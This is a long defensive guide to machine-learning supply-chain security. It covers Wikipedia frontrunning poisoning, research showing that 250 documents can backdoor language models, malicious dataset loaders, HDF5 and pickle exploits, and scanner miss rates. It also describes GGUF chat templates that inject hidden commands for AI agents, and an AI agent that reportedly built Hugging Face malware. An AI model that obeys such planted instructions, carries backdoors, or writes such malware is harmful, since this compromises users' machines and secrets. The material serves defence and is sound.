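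Nobody vetted the circulation pump page earlier, so no trusted hash of it exists. The engineer can compute one now, but it would only show whether later copies match today's page, including any poison already in it. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, has the same problem because no curator checks its pages. A large change to a page is not a warning sign, because honest owners often rewrite their pages.

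For web-crawled data, NSA recommends checking that sources agree, for example by accepting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites. This check would keep photos of a common thermostat but discard the only photo of a rare valve, which might be the one a company needs most. NSA advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

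### Frontrunning poisoning

Hashes also fail if an attacker changes the data just before the publisher computes them. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning and studied it on Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Wikipedia doesn't allow programs to crawl its live pages and offers complete copies, called snapshots, instead. At the time of the study, Wikipedia began a new English snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit rarely gets into a snapshot unless it is made shortly before the copying program reaches the page. An edit timed this way will probably be copied, and it stays in that snapshot permanently even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later.

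An attacker can use public information to predict when a Wikipedia article will be copied into a snapshot, and edit it just before then. Several programs copy the articles in numerical order at a steady rate, taking nearly a day in total, and Wikipedia publishes the start time. An article copied six hours into the last snapshot will be copied about six hours into the next one. The researchers worked out the earlier copying times by checking which publicly recorded edits had made it into each snapshot. Allowing for all the uncertainties, they estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour on average. About 32% of the corrections in their data took longer than that.

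A malicious edit to Wikipedia ends up in a snapshot only if it is made before the page is copied and is not undone by then. If attackers chose the best moment to edit, 6.5% of their edits would end up in the English snapshot, under pessimistic assumptions about timing. Across 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. The researchers calculated these figures from past edits and did not edit any pages themselves.

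NSA reports that attackers could poison "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia", but the figure is better read as the success rate of a single well-timed edit. An attacker who makes 100 such edits can expect six or seven to get through, and repeated attempts on the same page would improve the odds. Poisoning 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia would require editing every article, and Wikipedia would block the attacker long before they finished.

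Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to keep malicious edits out of Wikipedia snapshots. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect roughly 90% of articles from a malicious edit made at a random time. Alternatively, it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before release. The researchers estimated that this would remove 90% of bad edits, up from 50%. Both methods depend on someone recognising the edit as malicious, so neither would stop changes that look fine to a human reader.

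Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the study doesn't report any change to the snapshots. In May 2025, the NSA still described their timing as known. Users can partly protect themselves by waiting for the next snapshot and leaving out any passage that no longer appears in it.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Whether a few thousand edits matter depends on how much poisoned data an attack requires. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), that is 260 million poisoned tokens, and the number grows with the dataset. If an attack's success depends on this percentage, large models are well protected by the size of their training data.

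Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models received far more clean data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

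The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Each one began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

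The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models did not protect the largest ones.

Fine-tuning, which the heating company does, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it performed about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model, so routine testing would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

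These results cast doubt on the NSA's advice, published five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. In the experiments, mixing in more clean data hardly helped. Later training on clean data alone did weaken a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but slowly and by varying amounts. An engineer who suspects poisoning would do better to find and remove the poisoned documents than to dilute them.

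Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so their result with 250 documents may not hold for every AI system. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the safety training given to commercial models, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past filters that could easily catch pages of gibberish. On Wikipedia, at a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 edits into one snapshot would take about 3,800 attempts, which volunteers would surely notice.

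The experiment does show why the size of a dataset matters for inspection. If someone hides 250 recognisably bad records among 50,000 e-mails, an engineer who reads 1,000 e-mails chosen at random has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one bad record. If the 250 records are hidden among 10 million web pages instead, the chance is only 2.5%. The heating company can realistically check its own e-mails by hand, but for anything much larger it depends on automatic filters or on the publisher.

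### Datasets that harm the computer opening them

A poisoned dataset does its damage through the model trained on it, but an attacker can also build a dataset that harms the computer that opens it, before any training begins. The simplest way is to include a malicious loading script. Hugging Face's *datasets* library, which many engineers use to download and read data, used to let publishers include a Python script that fetched and arranged their files, and anyone who loaded the dataset ran the script. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes the same arrangement for models. If a user agrees to trust remote code, the publisher's Python runs on the user's machine with full system privileges and can install a keylogger or send files elsewhere.

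A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* explains that the site had to switch off its online preview for datasets with scripts because people abused the scripts. The reply recommends plain formats such as CSV (a text table) or Parquet (a compact format for large tables).

Version 4.0.0 of the library dropped support for scripts, which made some popular datasets unusable until someone converted them. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that GAIA, a test set for AI assistants, would no longer load. A maintainer replied that they had no time to fix it. In another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user with the same problem learned that they could use a converted copy from a different account or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. The converted copy is the better choice because going back to the old version brings back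 the risk. However, the copy comes from a new source, so the engineer has to repeat the intake checks.

A dataset without scripts can still be unsafe, because its configuration files can carry code. Some programs treat these files as templates and fill in placeholders when they read them, for example to insert a year into a file name. Template systems such as Jinja2 can also evaluate expressions. Unless the program restricts these expressions, an attacker can put one that runs commands in what looks like an ordinary text file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists this among the ways that an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026.

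The same intruder also obtained secrets using data files that contained no code. A file in HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers, can give the path to another file that holds some of its data. This is useful when a laboratory keeps its measurements on a separate disk. Heber (2026), who heads the group that maintains HDF5, explains that the attacker uploaded valid HDF5 files whose paths pointed to files on Hugging Face's server. One path led to the settings of the running program, which often include passwords and tokens. The server read the files at those paths as if they were data and returned their contents to the attacker.

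According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face restricted the web addresses that a dataset could refer to, which blocked the intruder's earlier attempts. The intruder then switched to referring to files on the server's own disk. The HDF5 library worked as designed, so a virus scan or a search for hidden code would have found nothing wrong with the upload.

*HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, a post on the HDF Group's forum, advises services to reject outside references unless they need them, and to list any they find without following them. If a service has to allow some, it should limit them to approved folders. The boiler dataset doesn't need outside references, so the engineer can refuse any file that contains one.

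### Opening a dataset safely

The engineer should refuse remote code and choose a plain format whenever the publisher offers one. But a setting that blocks remote code works only if the library enforces it correctly. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used library for running models. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a publisher's Python file to the user's disk before checking whether the user had agreed to trust it. The user still had to agree before the file could run, which made the flaw less serious, but refusing should also have kept the file off the disk.

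For this reason, the program that opens the files should run in an isolated worker, a temporary environment with as few permissions as possible. Downloading the files needs an internet connection and sometimes an access token, but opening them needs neither, so the engineer can use a separate program to download the files without opening them. The worker then opens them with no internet connection, no tokens, and access only to the dataset's folder and an output folder. It converts the photos and captions to a plain format, and the engineer deletes the worker when it has finished.

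If the boiler dataset contained the same trap as the HDF5 files, this worker would have no passwords to read and no way to send anything out. Elastic also recommends an alert when a program that reads untrusted data starts a command shell or a download tool. The alert should produce few false alarms here, because a program that converts photos of boilers does not need to start either.

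## Opening model files without running hostile code

The photos are ready, but the company has too few to train a model from scratch, so the engineer plans to take a model that already recognises everyday objects and fine-tune it on boiler parts. Many suitable models on the hub are pickle files, and opening one can run a stranger's code. Among the problems developers reported, Nguyen and colleagues counted more cases of unsafe loading than of all data problems together. Safer formats exist, but attackers have started to use the scripts, configuration files and templates that come with them.

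### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding a Python object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Python runs it on a simple interpreter, which keeps its working values in a stack. Instructions add values to the top of the stack or take them off. Some add a number, a word or a list. Others look up a Python function by name and add that. Another takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back. When the program ends, the value on top of the stack is the loaded object.

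The function calls are needed because PyTorch keeps weights in its own type of array, and pickle has no built-in instruction for making one. When someone saves a model, PyTorch gives pickle the name of a function that can rebuild the array, along with the function's arguments, and pickle writes both into the file. For a 3 × 3 image filter, the arguments would include the array's shape and the location of its nine numbers.

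The interpreter doesn't check whether a function has anything to do with weights, so a file can name almost any function on the computer, including ones that delete files or start other programs. An attacker can add such a call to a working model, which then loads and recognises photos as well as before. The call runs during loading, so the damage happens before the engineer tests the model's answers. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face have collected details about the machine, stolen credentials, and opened connections that let an attacker type commands.

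Pickle is still common because it can save nearly any Python object with one line of code. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% contained a pickle model. The repositories with pickle models were downloaded more than 2.1 billion times a month. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users probably never opened the pickle file. The other 400 million were from repositories that offered only pickle, which included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. The share may have changed since, but downloads of pickle models were still rising at the time.

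### A safetensors file, byte by byte

A safetensors file has three parts: the length of a header, the header itself, and the raw numbers. Suppose a model has only four weights, in a 2 × 2 array named "w", and each takes up 2 bytes. Following the layout in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the complete file would be:

| Position | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1 to 8 | 56 | Length of the header in bytes |
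| Bytes 9 to 64 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` | Name, number type, shape and location of the array |
| Bytes 65 to 72 | 0.5, −1, 2, 0.25 | The weights, as 16-bit numbers |

The offsets count from the first byte after the header, so the array fills bytes 0 up to, but not including, byte 8. The loader can check this against the shape, because 2 × 2 numbers at 2 bytes each take 8 bytes. The whole file must be 8 + 56 + 8 = 72 bytes long. A real model has hundreds of arrays and gigabytes of numbers, but its file has the same three parts.

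Nothing in this layout can specify a function to call. Whoever makes a pickle file chooses which functions run when it is loaded, but a safetensors loader runs only its own code, which copies numbers into arrays. Independent auditors have examined the format. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, headers are limited to 100 MB so that a malformed file can't use up the computer's memory.

Because the format is so simple, the four numbers in the example are useless without separate software to do the right calculation with them. A pickle file can include a complete model object, but a safetensors file needs the architecture to come from somewhere else. The engineer already has well-known architectures in an installed library, but the publisher of a new one often supplies it as Python scripts, which means the engineer is again running a stranger's code.

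Safetensors also doesn't protect against harmful behavior trained into the weights. If Souly and colleagues had saved their poisoned models as safetensors, the files would have loaded safely and the backdoors would still have worked. When a publisher converts a model to safetensors, the old pickle file often stays in the repository for users with older software. The engineer should download only the safetensors file and the configuration it needs, because some programs may load the pickle file by default.

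### Code that arrives beside the weights

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, does not run a publisher's remote code by default. On 24 November 2026, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama, a popular open language model. The security company JFrog found that it contained a program for stealing credentials instead of weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who loaded the model with remote code allowed ran the program before the library read any weights.

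The program collected the running software's settings, including any passwords, and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository. Blocking all internet traffic except to Hugging Face would therefore not have stopped the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from the site but not to upload to it.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and tested the malware. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. The attacker had also put the program into two pickle files and tried an attack through the chat template, a file that formats conversations for the model. By default, PyTorch 2.6 and later blocks the pickle files and Transformers blocks the template attack, so remote code was the most promising method of attack.

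Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Refusing pickle files alone would not have protected anyone from this model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim.

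Leaving the remote code setting off should prevent this attack, but for about six months it did not do so reliably. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the flaw, which researchers disclosed in June 2026. Transformers copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its own internal settings, including one that selects a fast version of part of the calculation. A publisher could use that entry to make the library download Python code from another repository and run it without a warning, even with remote code off.

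The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers that also had an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security estimates that the vulnerable versions had 232 million downloads, and *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeats that figure. The kernels package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is the number of exposed computers, but the kernels figure is the better guide to how many could have been attacked.

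Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the library now blocks such configuration entries and asks for consent before it loads such code from an untrusted source. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads, partly because the release notes gave the fix little prominence. The official record in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, a wider range than Pluto Security gives. Either way, the engineer needs a version after 5.8.1 because of the flaw that CERT/CC described.

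### GGUF files and their chat templates

Most people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF. A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, a table of metadata, a table that lists the arrays, padding, and the weights. Like safetensors, it has no instruction for calling functions. However, the metadata includes a chat template, a small program in the template language Jinja2. Before each reply, the software uses the template to combine the system's instructions, the earlier messages and the user's question into the text that the model reads.

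Someone who edits the template can add instructions to that text, and the user won't see them in the chat window. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* describes tests of this method on eighteen models and four programs that run them. Speakers at a conference of the software-security organisation OWASP (2026) pointed out that the template runs every time the model answers and that almost nobody inspects it. Models in safetensors format also have chat templates, in a separate file, so changing the weights format doesn't remove this risk.

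These attacks have now moved from the laboratory to Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models, both language models that supposedly answer anything. Each file contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's computer, placed after the last array. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the tables, so the program had no effect on how the models worked. On 26 November, days after uploading the files, Mir2k changed both templates so that the models began every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would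 extract and start the program hidden in the model file.

The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. But ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading the models did not run anything by itself. The attack needed someone to run an unexplained command, and anyone who downloaded the files before 26 November had the hidden program without the command. A repository can therefore become harmful after it has been checked, which is a good reason to pin the exact version of the model that was checked.

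The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a model aimed at security specialists. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The instruction would do nothing in an ordinary chat, but an AI agent with permission to run commands might follow it. Because "What is" is such a common phrase, most users with such an agent would have triggered the instruction.

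A safetensors loader would have rejected the Mir2k files, because it refuses any file longer than its header specifies. It would not have stopped timdedid, whose attack was entirely in the template. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag any of the live files. Hugging Face later disabled the five repositories. By then total downloads had risen to 2,807, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), and a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models. Some people will have downloaded a file more than once or never run it, so there were fewer victims than downloads, and quite possibly very few.

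Even a GGUF file with a clean template can cause harm if the software that reads it has a bug. *Bleeding Llama* describes a specially made file that caused a program to leak the contents of its memory while converting the model to a different number type. Keeping the software up to date is the main protection.

### Restricted loading

PyTorch has a restricted mode for loading pickle files, which has been on by default since version 2.6. In this mode, the interpreter accepts only a short list of functions that rebuild ordinary PyTorch models, and stops with an error if the file calls for anything else. This is safer than blocking a list of dangerous functions, because it also blocks functions that nobody has thought about.

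The short list also blocks many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the restricted mode will not load. The blocked models used 36 functions outside the list, many of them from well-known libraries such as NumPy. A user can add functions to the list but has to judge whether each one is safe.

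Some libraries deal with these refusals by turning the restricted mode off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this inside its own loading function, so users who never changed the setting lose its protection without knowing. The heating company has a similar problem. YOLO, a popular family of image models, is a natural choice for recognising boiler parts, but the restricted mode refused all 63 YOLO models that Kellas and colleagues tried.

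### How often scanners are wrong

If a model won't load in the restricted mode, the engineer may use a scanner. Most scanners search a pickle file for the names of functions known to be dangerous. Some, such as ModelTracer, load the file and monitor what it does. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and displays the results. Its pickle scanner marked some functions as suspicious in a Flair model with over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to read both its instructions and the library's source code, which few users would do.

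An attacker can also test a file against public scanners and keep changing it until none of them flags it. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) created 3,000 malicious files of three types and tested five open-source tools on each file. The tools missed the malicious file in 48.5% of the 15,000 tests. They missed the most evasive type in 63% of its tests, and an example of that type also passed every scanner on Hugging Face.

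The results behind the averages differ greatly between tools. The table compares these results with an earlier test by Kellas and colleagues, who used 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | Malicious files missed, Kellas and colleagues (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 252) | Malicious files missed, Pradhan and colleagues (of 3,000) | Harmless models flagged or refused (of 3,000) |
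|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| PickleScan | Not tested | Not tested | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 | 319 (10.6%) | 0 |
| Fickling | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 2,834 (94.5%) |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | 0 | 95 (37.7%) | 961 (32.0%) | 54 (1.8%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) | Not tested | Not tested |

ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious files in the first test and none in the second, probably because the files came from different sources. In the first test, 82 of the 84 files were ones that scanners had already found on Hugging Face, so they were examples of attacks that scanners recognise. Pradhan and colleagues designed the files in the second test to get past scanners. A clean result from ModelScan therefore shows that a file is not a familiar attack, but the file could still be malicious.

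Fickling missed nothing, but it also flagged nearly every harmless model. A developer who saw that many warnings would soon stop reading them.

The restricted mode's 32% miss rate comes entirely from the most evasive type of file. It missed 961 of 1,000 such files but stopped every file of the other two types, so its chance of stopping an attack depends almost entirely on the type of attack. Pradhan and colleagues wrote a correction that improved its results, but until PyTorch users have something like it, the restricted mode is only one layer of protection and does not make it safe to open a stranger's file on a machine with customer records.

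The two tests also gave different results for harmless models. The restricted mode refused 38% of them in the earlier test and under 2% in the test by Pradhan and colleagues. A quarter of the harmless models in the earlier test were YOLO models, while Pradhan and colleagues took theirs from the most popular models for generating text. The restricted mode will seldom inconvenience people who work with language models, but those who work with YOLO will find it useless.

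### What an alarm means when malicious files are rare

A scanner with a low error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories in the Malspark scan as 226,310, of which five were malicious. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It will raise 226,305 × 0.001 = 226 false alarms, along with the five real ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

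5 / (5 + 226) ≈ 2%.

For half of its alarms to be real, the scanner could raise only five false alarms in 226,305 files, a rate of about 0.002%. None of the tests above included enough harmless models to measure a rate that low. A tool that flags none of 3,000 harmless models could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The right response to an alarm depends on who receives it. If the hub deleted all 231 flagged repositories, it would remove 226 harmless ones, so someone has to check each alarm by hand, which would take about 58 hours at fifteen minutes each. A second scanner could shorten the list if it made different mistakes, but two scanners with similar lists of dangerous functions would probably make the same ones. For the engineer, an alarm raises the chance that a file is malicious from about 1 in 45,000 to about 1 in 46. The file is still unlikely to be malicious, but the hub has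 plenty of other models, so the engineer can easily choose another.

The count of five includes only what this scan could detect on one day. It looked for harmful templates and hidden data, and would not have found a backdoor in the weights. The scan ran two days after Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories in the JFrog case. *Canary*, which also checks the templates of GGUF models on Hugging Face, reports 24 malicious ones among 185,000 models. The two projects may have scanned at different times or defined "malicious" differently, but a nearly fivefold difference shows how uncertain the base rate is. If there were actually 50 malicious files and the scanner caught them all, about 18% of its alarms would be real.

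The average rate for the whole hub is also a poor guide to any particular file, because a model from a week-old account that advertises "uncensored" answers is more likely to be malicious than one from an established research group.

### PickleBall's rules for each library

Scanners and the restricted mode use the same list for every model. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built, generates a separate list for each library. It needs only the library's source code and the type of model the user expects to load, so it can do this before anyone opens the suspicious file.

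PickleBall starts from the definition of that model type and finds the types of object such a model contains, then the types those objects contain, and so on until there are no new ones. It also records the functions that rebuild these objects. From this it produces a list of names that the file may look up and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For the current version of YOLO, the first list has 1,816 names and the second has 61. Analysing a library took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing the lists added less than half a millisecond to a typical load.

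Python makes this analysis difficult because a program can add attributes to an object after creating it. A training program might add notes about the optimizer, for example. PickleBall therefore substitutes an inert placeholder when a file looks up a name that is not on the list, and raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. Twelve Flair models loaded this way because nothing needed the missing notes.

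PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), while the restricted mode loaded 157 (62.3%). The whole improvement came from four libraries whose models the restricted mode always refuses. PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models for Flair and 10 of 14 for PyAnnote, a speech analysis library. Both methods loaded every model for eleven of the other twelve libraries, and PickleBall did slightly worse on the twelfth.

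YOLO models account for most of PickleBall's failures. PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models for the current version of YOLO and 4 of 12 for an older one, mostly because the files and the library use different names for the same component. Without the YOLO models, its success rate would have been 96%. That is good news for most users, but the heating company would still have less than a one-in-three chance of opening the model it wants.

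PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files may also overstate the protection it gives. It limits which functions a file can call, but an attacker might find a harmful way to combine the permitted ones. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out. Pradhan and colleagues didn't test PickleBall, because someone has to specify the library and model type each time, so nobody knows how well it would work against their most evasive files. Kellas and colleagues also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them. A small company adopting it now would probably have to do some of this work itself.

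### Converting a model in isolation

If no safe loader accepts the YOLO model, the engineer can open the pickle file once, copy the weights into a safetensors file, and never use the original again. Any hostile code runs when the pickle file is opened, so this conversion has to take place in an isolated worker like the one that opened the boiler dataset. Hugging Face and other sites offer conversion tools, but a tool that runs on the engineer's own laptop gives no protection by itself.

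A separate program first downloads one fixed version of the repository. The worker then loads the model using the official YOLO library, which the engineer had already installed from its usual source, and writes out the weights. On the training server, the engineer creates an empty model from the same library and loads the converted weights into it. To check the conversion, the engineer runs the same hundred photos through the original model in the worker and the converted model on the server, and compares the outputs.

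This comparison finds conversion mistakes but can't rule out an attack, because hostile code in the worker could change the weights before saving them and still give matching answers to the test photos. But a safetensors file can contain only numbers, so the worst the code could pass on to the server is a poisoned model, a risk the engineer already faced. The engineer should record the hashes of the original and converted files together.

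Keeping the worker offline matters more for models than for datasets, because model libraries often fetch more files on their own. Pluto Security's attack required the library to download a second repository, which it could not have done in this worker. Underhill gives similar advice for evaluating outside models, and also recommends keeping long-lived passwords and keys off any machine that loads such models.

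The original file can contain hostile code even if nothing suspicious happens when the worker opens it. The program hidden in the Mir2k models checked for a virtual machine or analysis tools before it continued, and hostile code in a pickle file could do the same. The engineer should therefore always delete the original after converting it.

Conversion can't help with a model that needs the publisher's own Python files, because those files run every time the model loads. Someone has to read them, lock the model to the version they read, and keep it isolated for as long as the company uses it. For a GGUF model, the equivalent of conversion is to rebuild the file without any extra data and replace its template with one that someone has read. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks for extra data, inspects the template, and can rebuild the file without changing the weights.

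### Load, convert, isolate or refuse

In the table below, "load" means opening the file on an ordinary work machine with up-to-date software and remote code switched off. "Isolate" means opening it only where it has no access to secrets or the network. A publisher counts as known if the company has a reason to trust it and has verified the file's signature or hash through a separate source. A familiar name on the page is not enough, because attackers publish models under counterfeit names.

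| Format | Known publisher, verified file | Unknown publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors, with an architecture from an installed library | Load | Isolate while reading the configuration and template and testing the model; then load that exact version |
| GGUF | Load, after reading the template | Convert: rebuild the file and supply a reviewed template; never run commands that the model prints |
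| Pickle that the restricted mode accepts | Convert in isolation, then load the safetensors copy | Convert in isolation, or refuse if a similar model exists in safetensors |
| Pickle that the restricted mode refuses | Convert in isolation, using PickleBall if it supports the library | Refuse |
| Any format that needs the publisher's Python files | Isolate permanently, after reading the files and fixing the version | Refuse |
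| Optimizer and other training-state files in pickle | Isolate, and only to resume a training run | Refuse; the finished model doesn't need them |

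## Storing data and models

The heating company now has a set of checked photos, a converted image model and six years of customer records. Suppose it has also fine-tuned all 70 billion weights of its language model, which produced a 140 GB checkpoint. These files will probably stay on its disks for years. The engineers should classify them by sensitivity, limit the number of copies, encrypt what they keep, store the keys separately, record each version, make backups, and finally delete what they no longer need. The order matters because, for example, if they encrypt the main folder without looking for other copies, those copies stay readable.

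### Classifying the files

The NSA recommends classifying data by its sensitivity and the protection it needs, and generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. For example, if customer e-mails are confidential, the replies a model drafts from them should generally be confidential too.

This is a good default, but it can be too strict. A chart of complaints per month also comes from the e-mails, yet it reveals nothing about any customer. If engineers have to protect it like a card number, they will soon stop taking the labels seriously. Someone should therefore be able to lower a file's classification after checking it.

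Engineers should record separately how much harm the disclosure, alteration or loss of each file would cause, because a single label for secrecy doesn't cover all three. For example, a company that starts from a base model anyone can download has no reason to hide its copy, but an attacker who altered that copy would affect every model trained from it.

### Copies that people forget

Most of the copies below appear without anyone deciding to make them.

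| Copy | How it appears | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints | The training tool saves one at regular intervals | Keep the latest two during training and only the chosen one afterwards |
| Caches | Software libraries keep downloaded models and processed datasets in a hidden folder | Put the folder on an encrypted disk; empty it when the project ends |
| Notebooks (documents that combine code with its results) | The file saves any customer records that the code displayed | Clear the results before storing or sharing the file |
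| Evaluation logs | The test program saves every question and answer | Classify them like the test data; delete them on a schedule |
| Text indexes and embeddings | A search system copies the documents it searches | Classify them like the documents; update them after every deletion |

According to Google, checkpoints are generally temporary, and developers choose one at the end of training. Keeping two checkpoints instead of ten would reduce the company's 1.4 TB of weights to 280 GB and leave eight fewer copies that could be stolen. The second checkpoint is useful if the training program crashes while saving the latest one.

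The indexes are easy to overlook because they don't look like documents. Suppose the chatbot can look up old repair reports before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The indexing software splits the reports into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives their text to the model, so the index usually contains a second full copy of the reports. Keeping only the embeddings would not make the index safe, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct much of a passage from its embedding.

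Some copies of the data are outside the company. Google warns that AI services accessed through an API may keep their own logs. Engineers can't delete these logs themselves, so before sending any customer data, they need to find out how long the provider keeps them.

The engineers can find exact copies of the checkpoint by searching their disks for files with the same hash. They can find copies of the e-mails by adding an invented customer with an unusual name to the raw export and searching for that name a few months later. The name search also finds partial and edited copies, but not copies in compressed or encrypted files.

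### Envelope encryption

Encrypting the checkpoint creates a new problem, which is where to keep the key. If the key is on the same disk, a thief gets both. If it is in a separate key service, the company doesn't want to send 140 GB there every time it saves or loads the model. Envelope encryption solves this by using one key for the file and a second key to encrypt the first. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure, which for this checkpoint would be:

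1. The training server generates a random 256-bit data key, which is only 32 bytes long.
2. The server encrypts the checkpoint with the data key. Google Cloud recommends AES-256 in Galois/Counter Mode, which also reveals later changes to the encrypted file. One operation in this mode can handle at most about 69 GB, so the software has to split the checkpoint into at least three pieces.
3. The server sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts it with a master key and sends it back.
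4. The server stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted checkpoint. It then erases the unencrypted data key from its memory, as AWS's *GenerateDataKey*, a manual page from the cloud company Amazon Web Services, recommends.

To load the model, the server sends the encrypted data key to the key service, gets the original data key back, and uses it to decrypt the checkpoint. The master key never leaves the service. Google Cloud's service accepts at most 64 KiB per request, so encrypting the checkpoint directly with the master key would take more than two million requests.

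The company can also change the master key without re-encrypting the 140 GB checkpoint. The key service decrypts the 32-byte data key with the old master key and encrypts it with the new one. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (January 2026) announced this feature for S3, AWS's file storage service. According to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*, the change typically takes milliseconds for a file of any size. Previously, AWS customers had to rewrite the whole file to change its master key.

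Providers disagree about how often to rotate master keys, which means creating new versions of them. Google Cloud recommends rotating them regularly and after any suspected incident. AWS advises against routine rotation unless a law or contract requires it. It sees no security benefit because it keeps every old version so that customers can still open old files. AWS is right about files that the company has already encrypted, because anyone with permission to decrypt them before the rotation can still do so afterwards.

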